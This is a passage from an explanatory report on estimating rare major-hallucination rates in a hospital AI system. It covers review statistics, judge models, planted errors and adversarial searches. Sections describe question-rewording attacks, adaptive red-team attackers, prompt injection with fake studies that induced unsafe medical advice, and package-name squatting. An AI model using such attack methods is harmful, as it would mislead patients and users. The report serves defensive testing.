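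The models in this experiment date from 2024, and newer ones probably ask better questions. The researchers also scored people's decisions, not hallucinations. The experiment still shows a general weakness in tests that supply complete, well-organised descriptions, because a system given an incomplete description has more gaps to fill with invented details.

Simulated users can make a system look worse as well as better. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had real and simulated customers bring the same retail tasks to an assistant that ran on GPT-4o. The assistant succeeded 30.8% of the time with real Americans on tasks it never completed for simulated customers, but only 39.0% of the time with real people on tasks it completed 60% of the time in simulation. It also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with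 speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), a difference that a single simulated customer would have hidden. Among people aged 55 and over, that gap was 19 percentage points.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real participants and found that simulated users were too cooperative and rarely frustrated or ambiguous, which inflated success rates. Simulation is a cheap way to find faults early in development. But 1,000 simulated conversations without a major hallucination give an upper bound on the rate of major hallucinations only for simulated patients, so the hospital needs cases from real patients.

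### Correcting the bound for missed errors

Once the cases are representative, the next concern is what the reviewers missed. A reviewer's sensitivity is the share of real major hallucinations that the reviewer catches. If the failure rate is p and the sensitivity is s, each output has a probability of p × s of containing a major hallucination that the reviewer notices. The probability that the reviewer reports none in n outputs is therefore

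(1 − p × s)^n

This is the earlier formula with p × s in place of p, so the rule of three now gives p × s ≈ 3/n. Dividing by s gives the corrected bound:

p ≈ 3 / (n × s)

| Sensitivity | Upper bound after 1,000 clean outputs | Clean outputs needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30% | about 3,000 |
| 90% | 0.33% | about 3,300 |
| 70% | 0.43% | about 4,300 |
| 50% | 0.60% | about 6,000 |
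| 25% | 1.20% | about 12,000 |

With reviewers who catch 70% of major hallucinations, the hospital's clean test is compatible with about 430 failures per 100,000 outputs instead of 300.

A single figure for sensitivity averages over errors that reviewers catch at very different rates. Reviewers might catch nearly every invented dose but few invented details of family history. The figure is only right if the errors used to measure it resemble the ones the system makes.

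### How often experts miss errors and disagree

Doctors can miss most of the errors in AI-written text when they are busy with other work. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits. Medical Economics reported that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

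If those numbers apply to each error separately, the physicians' sensitivity was only 25% to 35%. They were answering messages, and a reviewer whose only task is to look for hallucinations should do better. This is a reason not to count ordinary users' corrections as a test. If the hospital's 1,000 "clean" outputs were just notes that busy doctors had signed, the upper bound would be around 1% instead of 0.3%.

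Seeing the AI's answer first can also mislead an expert. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. A hospital could reduce this effect by having reviewers list the important facts in a transcript before they read the system's note.

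Agreement between reviewers is easier to measure than sensitivity, but the usual figures can mislead. If two reviewers each flag one output in 100 but never the same one, they agree on 98% of the outputs without agreeing on a single hallucination. Statisticians therefore use kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

In the Ghent study, 31 clinicians each reviewed the same 30 summaries, and their agreement on hallucinations was low (kappa 0.235). A broader measure of reliability across all the questions was 0.945, partly because most questions were about layout and nearly everyone answered yes to those. A reader who saw only the second number would think the reviewers agreed about almost everything.

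Clinicians disagreed partly about what counts as an error. One letter listed vitamin D among a patient's medicines on admission but did not mention it at discharge, and the model described it as "unchanged". Some clinicians called this a hallucination and others did not. Better training for the clinicians would not settle such cases unless the instructions covered them.

### Judge models

A judge model is a language model that grades another model's outputs. It can grade thousands of outputs cheaply, which makes it attractive for the large tests needed to measure low failure rates. However, how well it finds errors varies greatly between tasks.

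*Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judge models on feedback about 366 faulty programs written by high school students. The judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught under 25% of the invalid feedback. If the hospital's review caught errors at that rate, its bound would rise from 0.3% to at least 1.2%.

In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge model graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. Human raters considered 28.0% of the answers incorrect, and the judge rejected nearly all of these (27.1 of the 28.0 percentage points), for a sensitivity of about 97%. It also rejected 15% of the answers that the humans accepted. This judge had an official answer to compare with each response. A judge checking a new patient's note would have no such answer, although it could at least compare the note with the transcript.

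Judges also differ in which kind of error they make more often. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which concerns human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, while ChatGPT did the opposite.

Combining several judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. If three judges each missed 30% of errors independently, only 2.7% of errors would get past all three. But *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that judges tended to make the same mistakes, so majority voting was not a reliable improvement. *Beyond Consensus* got better results by rejecting an output even when only a minority of judges objected, though the judges' low sensitivity limited the gain.

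A zero from an automated check may not reflect the quality of the outputs. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated check failed none of 100 test conversations, but a human analyst found 23 defects in them. The assistant's failures included adding items that the customer had not requested.

The judge model had recorded many such problems, with notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. The automatic check ignored those notes because the developers had set it to fail a conversation only if the assistant crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule. The corrected bound divides by the check's sensitivity, which may be zero because the check caught 0 of 23 known defects. If it is zero, the bound gives no upper limit.

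When a judge does flag some outputs, a standard formula can correct the count. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models. It uses specificity, the share of outputs without a major hallucination that the judge correctly passes:

failure rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with 70% sensitivity and 96% specificity flags 5% of outputs. The corrected failure rate is 0.01/0.66, or 1.5%. If the specificity is really 97%, the rate is 3.0%, and if it is 95%, the rate is zero. When failures are rare, most flags are false alarms, so a small error in the assumed specificity can greatly change the corrected rate.

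Lee and colleagues therefore calculate an interval that includes the uncertainty in both of the judge's error rates. In one of their examples, it took about 200 human-graded answers to make that interval narrower than 10 percentage points, and an interval of about that width is still far too wide for a target of 0.1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable with weak judges, and that reusing one model's human grades for a new model assumes the judge has the same error rates on both models.

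For a test that is expected to find no major hallucinations, it is simpler to have experts check every output that the judge flags. The experts can dismiss the false alarms, so the hospital needs to know only the combined sensitivity of the judge and the experts.

### Measuring sensitivity with planted errors

The hospital cannot measure the reviewers' sensitivity from a clean test, because the test contains no known errors for them to catch or miss, but it can plant some. Someone who is not a reviewer adds major hallucinations to outputs that experts have carefully checked, then mixes the altered outputs in with the ordinary test outputs. The reviewers don't know which outputs have been altered. The share of planted errors they catch estimates their sensitivity. The altered outputs do not count towards n.

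Planting more errors gives a tighter bound. Suppose reviewers catch 14 of 20, or 70%. With so few planted errors, their true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 46%. To keep 95% confidence overall, the hospital can allow a 2.5% chance of error in this figure and another 2.5% in the test itself. The test then gives an upper bound of 0.37% before correction for errors the reviewers miss. Dividing by 0.46 raises the bound to 0.8%, nearly twice the 0.43% the hospital would get by treating the 70% as exact. If the reviewers catch 140 of 200, the bound is just under 0.6%.

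Researchers plant errors because natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable and expensive to label, as *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) explains. But planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. An altered dose might contradict another line of the same note, whereas a model that invents a dose may write the rest of the note to match. Reviewers who keep finding planted errors may also become more alert than they would be in a test with almost no errors.

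*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) shows how much a detector's results can depend on the way false answers are planted. It tested detectors that compare the meaning of an answer with its source. When the false answers were made by swapping answers between questions, the detectors separated them from correct ones with no false alarms. On HaluEval, a collection of plausible false answers written by ChatGPT, the false alarm rate was 100%.

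*The Semantic Illusion* describes the HaluEval answers as real hallucinations, but *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, classes them as synthetic because HaluEval's creators deliberately generated and selected them. If that is right, the experiment compared crude planted errors with subtle ones. It still shows that crude errors can make a detector look perfect, but it also suggests that carefully planted errors can be hard to detect.

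There is some direct evidence that results on planted errors carry over to real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector only on planted errors in reviews of scientific papers, then tested it on 1,161 real reviews. The detector caught all 20 hallucinations that human annotators had found, but this result does not account for any they missed. It also flagged 22.1% of the other reviews. *HALLMARK* (2026), which covers false citations, found no obvious surface differences between planted and real examples for most types. It does not claim that they are equivalent, because it had only about 5 to 20 real examples of each type.

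The hospital could make its planted errors more realistic by copying hallucinations from earlier tests, such as the 84 major ones that Asgari and colleagues found in GPT-4's notes. But these are probably easier to spot than average, since earlier reviewers caught them.

Another way to check reviewers is to have two people review the same outputs separately. When Zhang and colleagues had two annotators label 80 conversations independently, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. The second annotator caught 8 of the first's 15, or 53%, while the first caught 8 of the second's 9. Most of the disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed. This method needs no planted errors, but it can't reveal a defect that both people miss, so it tends to overestimate sensitivity. It also can't be used when neither reviewer finds anything.

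### Disagreement about what is major

Even when reviewers find every hallucination, the number they report as major depends on how they settle disagreements about severity. Suppose three doctors review the hospital's 1,000 outputs and find five hallucinations that one of them considers major and the other two consider minor. If a majority must agree that a hallucination is major, the test has no major hallucinations and the upper bound is 0.30%. If one vote is enough, the test has five and the upper bound is about 1.05%.

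Either rule can be reasonable, but the hospital has to choose one before the review starts. Also, whoever settles the disputes should not know how many major hallucinations the others have found. A senior doctor who knows that one more would make the system fail the test may find it easier to call a borderline case minor.

A numerical scale has the same problem. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians reviewed 356 AI-written notes and rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could cause if uncorrected. On such a scale, a test may have no errors rated 4 or above but several rated 3. Readers can apply their own threshold if the report gives the number of errors at each level.

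Some definitions of hallucination exclude errors before anyone rates their severity. In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) count a statement as a hallucination only if the model presents it without qualifying language. A note that says a patient "may have" an allergy nobody mentioned might therefore not count, yet a doctor could still withhold a useful drug because of it. Norman and colleagues also argue that subject experts should help build a test from the beginning, which would give those experts a chance to notice such gaps.

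A more specific rule can reduce disagreement. *Beyond Accuracy* (Doshi, 2026) lists kinds of medical language that could be dangerous if unsupported, including instructions to stop a drug, specific doses, and advice about whether to seek urgent care. Doshi's automatic score detects these phrases without checking whether they are correct, so it cannot identify hallucinations by itself. But the hospital could decide in advance to count any unsupported statement of these kinds as major, unless a reviewer explains in writing why it could not cause harm.

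Severity also depends on who reads the output. In *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025) imagine a patient with paranoid schizophrenia who tells a chatbot that a cartel is after them. Advice to go into hiding might be reasonable for someone in real danger, but it could strengthen this patient's delusion. A reviewer who pictures a typical user would probably pass the reply or mark it as minor. If the system will serve psychiatric patients, the hospital needs reviewers who understand such patients and can see who the user is when they grade each output.

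## Searching for inputs that trigger major hallucinations

A random test can easily miss failures on rare inputs, as the dialysis example showed, and some dangerous inputs are far rarer than dialysis patients. Suppose one in 10,000 records at the hospital contains a garbled clinical detail, and the system bases a harmful recommendation on that detail in half of these records. It would produce an average of five major hallucinations per 100,000 outputs, and a random test of 1,000 outputs would have a 95% chance of finding none of them. Testers who write 20 records that each contain such a detail will almost certainly see a failure.

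Those records are triggering inputs, meaning inputs that make a major hallucination much more likely than usual. Some arise by accident, and people design others. A search for them can show that a failure exists and roughly what sets it off, but not how often it occurs, because the testers picked the inputs for their difficulty. What one kind of input adds to the failure rate is

share of traffic × probability of failure on such inputs

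In this example that is 0.01% × 50%, or 0.005%. Reporting the 50% as the system's failure rate would overstate it by a factor of 10,000. The hospital can reweight the results of a test with extra dialysis cases because it knows what share of its patients are on dialysis, but it usually doesn't know what share of its records are garbled.

A random test that finds no major hallucinations can at least put an upper bound on the share of garbled records in traffic. If the system fails on half of garbled records, and the test puts an upper bound of 0.3% on the overall failure rate, then garbled records make up at most about 0.6% of traffic.

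### Unusual inputs that arise by accident

People can put false details in an input without intending harm, for example by mistyping a test result, mishearing a symptom or copying a line from another patient's notes. A model may then explain the false detail instead of questioning it. In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) link this tendency to training that often rewards agreement with the user over accuracy.

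Adiniaev and colleagues cite a finding from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York that models responded in detail to fabricated clinical inputs in up to 82% of cases. The paper is titled *Large Language Models Demonstrate Widespread Hallucinations for Clinical Decision Support*, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), physicians wrote 300 short cases, each with one false detail, such as an imaginary syndrome or laboratory test. The researchers gave the cases to six models, including GPT-4o and a distilled version of DeepSeek (a smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs). A response counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the false detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid, and passed if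 it expressed doubt, flagged a possible error or left the detail out.

The models hallucinated in 50% to 82.7% of cases. The distilled DeepSeek model did worst and GPT-4o did best, at 53%. Adding a one-line warning that the input might contain inaccuracies cut the average from 66% to 44% and GPT-4o's rate to 23%. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random, had no real effect.

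The 82% is the worst model's rate on cases that all contained a trap. If one case in 1,000 at the hospital contained such a detail, the same model would elaborate on it in about 0.08% of all cases, and only some of those responses would be major hallucinations. The warning is easy to add and worth trying. But GPT-4o still failed on more than one case in five when given the warning, and the hospital would also need to check that the warning doesn't make a system doubt details that are unusual but true.

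Models may be more likely to accept false details that sound professional. heise online's *Medical False Statements* describes a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that put more than 3.4 million queries to 20 models. Some of the queries used real discharge letters into which doctors had inserted false statements. Formal clinical language, which is mostly what the hospital's system will read, was particularly effective at misleading the models. *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation*, which appears to describe the same study, adds that more than half of the models accepted at least some invented recommendations in discharge notes, such as cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus.

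Rare names are another likely trigger. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* that models tend to make things up when they work with private code because they saw little of it in training. Models may also hallucinate about a drug that few patients take, because they can fill gaps in what they know with facts about a more common one. The hospital can test this by asking the same questions about common and rare drugs and comparing the results.

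A name that refers to nothing is the extreme case, and it makes grading easier. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, gave five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that does not exist. Any substantive explanation of such a thing is unsupported, so a reviewer can recognise a hallucination without searching the literature. The reviewer still has to judge its severity, since an invented treatment protocol could do more harm than an invented citation.

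A prompt can also ask for a detail that is missing from the input. A model that has learned to follow instructions can only comply by inventing one. Hong and colleagues tested this with 600 artificial images that lacked the requested detail, such as a clock without hands or a badge with an illegible name. They gave each image to three small models that accept both pictures and text, using five increasingly forceful prompts. The mildest asked whether the detail was visible, and the strongest demanded an answer and forbade refusal. Human annotators judged which of the 3,000 responses per model contained invented details.

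The models invented details far more often at the second level than at the first. After that, more pressure sometimes reduced the number of invented details. One model invented fewer at the fourth level than at the third, and another invented fewer at the fifth, perhaps because a hostile tone makes a model more likely to refuse. Asked at the first level whether the time on an unreadable watch was visible, one model correctly answered no. At the second level it said the watch seemed to show about 3:13, and under the most pressure it stated 3:13 as a fact.

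The change in task is a simpler explanation for the sharp rise than the urgent wording. The first prompt could be answered with "no", while the second asked the model to write out the name or time. A form with a compulsory field for the date of a patient's last tetanus injection may therefore be riskier than an impatient request from a doctor, and the hospital can reduce the risk by accepting "not recorded" as an entry. What a prompt asked for also mattered in Doshi's tests of small, older models, where prompts that invited advice on managing a condition produced substantially more language of the kind that could be dangerous if unsupported.

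Sometimes the information is present but conflicts with what the model learned in training. For example, if a specialist has put a patient on an unusually low dose, a model summarising the record may change it to the usual one. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) measured this kind of error with documents that deliberately contradicted common knowledge. GPT-5-mini gave answers faithful to the document 72% of the time and GPT-5-chat 92%, while both scored 100% on a set of ordinary documents. Some of the unfaithful answers may have been true, since the documents were false, but they would still be hallucinations in a system meant to rely on the patient's record.

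The evidence that very long inputs trigger hallucinations, perhaps because a model loses track of relevant facts, is weaker. Sharma and colleagues tested models on several datasets, including one of long financial documents full of tables. On that dataset, five commercial models answered faithfully 94% to 100% of the time, so length alone did them little harm. A much smaller model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, answered faithfully 66% of the time, compared with 88% on shorter, ordinary documents. But the financial questions also required more reasoning, so the gap may not be due to length. A hospital could isolate the effect of length by putting the same facts in a two-page file and a 200-page file and asking the same questions about each.

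### Rewording a question until the model fails

Testers can also automate the search. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, treat it as an optimization problem, in which a program looks for the wording of a question that is most likely to produce a wrong answer. Call the original question x₀, the reworded question x and the chosen wrong answer y\*. The problem is then to

maximize log P(y\* | x)

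subject to two constraints: x must mean the same as x₀, and x must be natural, coherent text.

P(y\* | x) is the probability that the model outputs the wrong answer y\* given the input x. The logarithm makes the calculation easier without changing which wording is best. Liang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so y\* was the letter of the wrong option to which the model assigned the highest probability.

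In each round of the search, one language model proposes several rewordings of the current question. The program measures how likely each makes the wrong answer and keeps those that make it more likely than the best wording so far. A second, stronger language model then checks whether each remaining rewording has the same meaning as the original, adds and omits nothing important, and has the same correct answer. The best wordings that pass become the starting point for the next round. For example, a question that asks for p in the equation 24 = 2p might become one that asks which value of p gives 24 when doubled.

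The experiment used 347 exam questions on which all seven target models preferred the correct answer. A search succeeded on a question if, within 30 tries, the model chose a wrong option and supported it with an explanation that was false or misrepresented the question. The table compares SECA's results on three of the models with those of GCG, an older method that tends to produce gibberish.

| Model | Original wording | Reworded by SECA | Altered by GCG |
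|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10% | 37% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3-3B | 48% | 80% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 64% | 81% | 10% |

These rates count a question as failed if any of 30 tries gives a wrong answer, so they are higher than the failure rates per answer. A question with a 2% chance of a wrong answer each time has a 45% chance of at least one in 30 tries, which is how even the original wordings could fail so often. The difference between the first two columns is the increase from using SECA. The wordings it found were mostly longer than the originals and used a more varied vocabulary.

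The requirement that rewordings keep the original meaning was looser than the results suggest. Liang and colleagues report no errors of meaning for these three models, but they measured those errors with the same model that had approved the rewordings. When two people checked a sample, one agreed with 77% of its approvals and the other with 68%. If the successful rewordings were similar to that sample, a quarter to a third of them changed the question's meaning, so getting a different answer to them isn't necessarily a failure.

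Multiple-choice exams are also very different from a hospital's work. In August 2026, Sharma and colleagues extended the method to open-ended answers based on supplied documents, which is much closer to that work. Their search could change the question but not the documents. For commercial models, whose internal probabilities they could not see, a judge model scored how badly each answer departed from the document, and the search kept the question wording that led to the worst score. The table shows the share of answers that were faithful to the documents before and after this search.

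| Model | Documents that contradict common knowledge | Ordinary documents | Long financial documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 72% → 22% | 100% → 76% | 94% → 72% |
| GPT-5-chat | 92% → 38% | 100% → 90% | 96% → 82% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 86% → 48% | 100% → 86% | 100% → 84% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 82% → 36% | 100% → 60% | 98% → 46% |

The middle column matters most for judging a clean test. All four models were faithful on every ordinary question as first worded, but each failed on some of those questions after the search reworded them. The sample was small. The paper reports 100 examples per dataset, but every percentage in this table is an even number, which suggests 50.

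Sharma and colleagues had a language model sort these failures by type. For the commercial models under this search, it labelled only 11% as unsupported or fabricated content, 29% as faulty reasoning, and 23% as refusals or claims of insufficient information. Refusals are not hallucinations, yet one version of the search for open models was designed to make the model reply that it was unable to answer. The fall from 72% to 22% therefore doesn't mean that the models invented content in 50 more of every 100 answers. Sharma and colleagues tested mainly small, fast models and left open whether larger ones that reason at length would fail in the same way.

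### Attackers who adapt to each answer

SECA tries to keep the meaning of a question, but a real attacker has no reason to. Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) used another language model as the attacker. It read the target's replies and chose its next move based on them.

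Pan and colleagues began with questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and selected 100 that each of 16 models had answered correctly. An attacker then altered the questions over up to five rounds, using six kinds of change, such as adding a distracting story, hinting at a wrong answer or inserting a physiologically impossible value. It overturned a median of 94% of the correct answers. Even o4-mini, the most resistant model, switched to a wrong answer on 69%. With more realistic, open-ended health questions, the attacker tested whether the six best models would still meet criteria they had first met, and they failed in 76% of cases on average.

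Some of the changes altered the question's meaning. The most effective change on the exam questions inverted them, asking, for example, which treatment is *not* suitable, and it succeeded 60% of the time on its own. A wrong answer to an inverted question is a real error, but it is weak evidence that ordinary rewording would have changed the original answer. An answer also counted as overturned if any round succeeded, so the 94%, like SECA's figures, is not a rate per answer.

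The study tested hallucination separately, without an adaptive attack, using 131 prompts selected because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had hallucinated on all of them. Pan and colleagues report that 15 newer models hallucinated on these prompts at an average rate of 74%, although their averages for the nine proprietary models (62.6%) and the six open ones (72.5%) imply about 67%. Neither number estimates the rate in deployment, because easy prompts were excluded. The result does show that prompts that made older models hallucinate often do the same to newer ones, so a collection of past failures is a good place for testers to start a search.

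Attackers can also hide instructions or false evidence in the text a model reads, which is called prompt injection. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* tested commercial models in simulated conversations with patients. The injections produced the intended unsafe advice in 102 of 108 trials, including 33 of the 36 with extremely high potential for harm. One of the two injection methods used fake studies and guidelines. A hospital tool that only staff can use is also exposed to these attacks if it reads letters and documents from outside the hospital.

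### When attackers register invented package names

An attacker can sometimes exploit a hallucination without controlling the model's input. Programmers build software from packages, ready-made code that they download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If an attacker registers one of these names and uploads malicious code under it, the next person who follows the model's advice installs that code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

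The first large measurement, *We Have a Package for You!*, appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. It covered 16 models and about 2.23 million recommended packages, of which 19.7% did not exist, according to Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026). Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem* gives rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. When the researchers repeated a request ten times, 43% of the invented names appeared every time. Such names are predictable, so an attacker can find them without seeing anyone else's requests.

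Many of the names are plausible because they combine real ones. Mynavi News reports that a model apparently merged the packages jscodeshift and react-codemod into "react-codeshift", and references to it spread to 237 code repositories. A security researcher registered the name to keep attackers from taking it, and the package was then downloaded. Root.cz describes an earlier experiment in which an empty package under another invented name got over 30,000 downloads in three months.

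The most recent follow-up, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), tested five leading models from 2026 with 199,840 requests for code. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages named in their outputs did not exist, about the same rate as for commercial models in 2024. Open models no longer did worse than commercial ones. At least 2.2% of each model's outputs contained an invented package name, so a test of even a few hundred similar requests would very probably find one.

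The follow-up also found that about 1% of the invented names were registered within six months. The researchers' own list of names had been publicly accessible by accident during that time, but the names on it were no more likely to be registered than others. But at least 23 of the names that models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it, and someone registered one invented name with malware after the tests.

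These cases show that a hallucination can become more severe without any change to the system. If nobody has registered the invented package name, the installation fails and the programmer notices the mistake. Once an attacker registers it, the installation succeeds, so testers who graded the output as minor may later have to grade the same output as major.

Checking that a package exists before installing it can miss many hallucinated packages. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the packages that small local models hallucinated already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes, so an existence check would approve all of them.

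### Do such inputs occur in practice?

A developer shown a failure from one of these searches may object that no real user would write that prompt. The objection is strong against GCG's gibberish. SECA's constraints weaken it, since they exclude nonsense and, apart from the errors noted above, changes of meaning. But a natural prompt can still be very rare, because any question can be asked in countless natural ways and the search returns the worst one it can find.

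Real users vary their wording in ways that can change a model's answer. In the Oxford experiment described earlier, two people gave very similar accounts of a brain haemorrhage and received opposite advice, although nobody had searched for wordings that would cause this. A hospital could measure the problem by collecting, say, ten real phrasings of each of 100 common questions and counting how often the answers conflict. It could also check a sample of past inputs to see how many have false details or missing records.

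The objection doesn't hold when there is an attacker, who can choose how often a prompt occurs. Suppose one input in ten million contains a certain trigger by chance. At 100,000 outputs a month, the hospital would see the trigger about once every eight years, but an attacker who knows it can send it a thousand times in a day.

This is also why an adapting attacker leaves no fixed failure rate to bound. If p is the failure rate on ordinary inputs, a the attacker's share of traffic and q the probability that an attack succeeds, the overall rate is

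(1 − a) × p + a × q

With p at 0.01% and q at 80%, the overall rate is 0.01% when there are no attacks, 0.81% when attacks make up 1% of traffic, and about 8% when they make up 10%. The attacker controls a and raises q by learning from each attempt. The hospital's 1,000 test cases came from a month without attacks, so their 0.3% bound applies only to p. More cases from the same month would tighten that bound but would not reduce the uncertainty about a or q.

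The hospital can still bound the success rate of one particular attack. If it runs a fixed search method on 300 randomly chosen questions and the method fails every time, its success rate on such questions is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The bound applies only to that method, with that number of attempts, against that version of the system, and an attacker who learns which method the hospital used can choose another.

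### What an unsuccessful search shows

How much a failed search proves depends on how good the search was. A team that had tried only GCG on Qwen-2.5-7B would have made the model fail on 0.6% of questions and might have called it robust. Repeating the original questions without any attack made it fail on 10%, and SECA made it fail on 37%. When Sharma and colleagues tested the open model Qwen3-4B on ordinary documents, two methods that swap individual words never succeeded, while two that rewrite the whole question succeeded 18% and 20% of the time.

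A team can check its search the way it checks its reviewers with planted errors. Someone outside the search team gives a copy of the system a hidden weakness, for example by instructing it to invent a dose whenever a record mentions a certain pair of conditions. If the searchers don't find this weakness, their failure to find any in the real system is little evidence that none exist. Finding it is only modestly reassuring, because planted weaknesses, like planted errors, may be easier to find than natural ones.

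"Red-teamed without major findings" could describe an afternoon of guessing or a month of systematic attacks, so a report of an unsuccessful search should list the methods, the starting inputs, the number of attempts, and how well the search found deliberately planted weaknesses.

### Fixing the class instead of the prompt

When a search finds a prompt that triggers a major hallucination, the quickest repair is to block that prompt or train the model on the right answer to it. This deals with only one of very many wordings. SECA searches by moving from one wording to its neighbours, so it would still be able to reach others if one prompt were blocked. Pan and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own method, since developers could tune a model to resist their particular attacks without making it more reliable.

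Before repairing a failure, it helps to describe the class it belongs to. If the system explained an imaginary syndrome, the class might be "records that mention a condition that does not exist". After the repair, someone who hasn't seen the repair writes 300 new records of that kind, with different conditions, specialties and styles. If the system handles all of them correctly, and they resemble real users' records, its failure probability within the class is below about 1%. If such records make up no more than 0.1% of traffic, the class adds at most about one failure per 100,000 outputs.

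The new records can also show that a repair was too narrow. The Mount Sinai warning was aimed at a whole class of failures, yet GPT-4o still failed 23% of the cases with it. Checking that a package exists catches names nobody has registered but misses the lookalikes. Repairs that don't depend on wording tend to be more reliable. If a company lets its coding tool install packages only from a list its engineers have approved, it doesn't have to predict which names the model will invent or which prompts will trigger them.

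## Estimating failure rates too low to count

Testers usually grade one answer per input. But a language model picks each word partly at random, so an input that produced a good answer in testing can later produce a harmful one. A system that summarises a discharge letter correctly once may invent a dose in one of its next 5,000 attempts at the same letter.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines elicitation probability as the probability that a fixed input produces the failure when the model answers it once. If that probability is 1 in 5,000, a single test of that input will miss the failure 99.98% of the time. The failure rate in deployment is the average elicitation probability over all real inputs. A rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that one input in 10,000 always fails, or that every input fails once in 10,000 answers. In the second case, an adversarial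 search for unusual inputs would find none that fail more often than the rest.

The zero-failure bound requires about 30,000 clean outputs to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Researchers have recently developed ways to estimate such rates from far fewer graded outputs. Most of these methods use information that a count of failures leaves out, such as the probability the model assigned to each word in its output.

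### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful output a test can miss when it collects only one answer per request. They gave 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details, to five models trained to refuse such requests. They first collected one answer per request, with the model always choosing the most likely next word, and then 10,000 answers per request with the usual randomness. A judge model decided which answers were harmful.

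| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These figures are for harmful requests, so they don't show that hallucinations would increase as sharply. But they show that a model can pass a test on nearly every input and still have a small chance of failing on most of them. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe after one answer and differed only under repeated sampling.

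A request was counted if even one of its 10,000 answers was harmful, so the judge's false alarms matter a great deal. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. The judge in this experiment was probably more accurate than that, at least on Olmo-3-7B's answers. It flagged 17.9% of the requests for that model, so if false alarms were spread evenly, they can't have been much more common than 1 in 50,000 answers. But refusals are easy to recognise, and a judge that looks for an invented dose in a long clinical note is unlikely to be as reliable.

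Repeated sampling also takes a lot of computation. The experiment used over three million answers per model. To measure an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 with a typical error of 10%, a tester has to see about 100 failures, which takes about a million answers to a single input.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces this cost by collecting the answers from an altered copy of the model that fails more often. The tester then corrects for the alteration by giving each answer a weight:

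w(y) = P(y | x) under the original model / P(y | x) under the altered model

Here x is the input and y is the complete answer. If the altered model is 2,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain answer, that answer has a weight of 1/2,000, or 0.0005. After k answers, the estimated elicitation probability is

(sum of the weights of the answers that failed) / k

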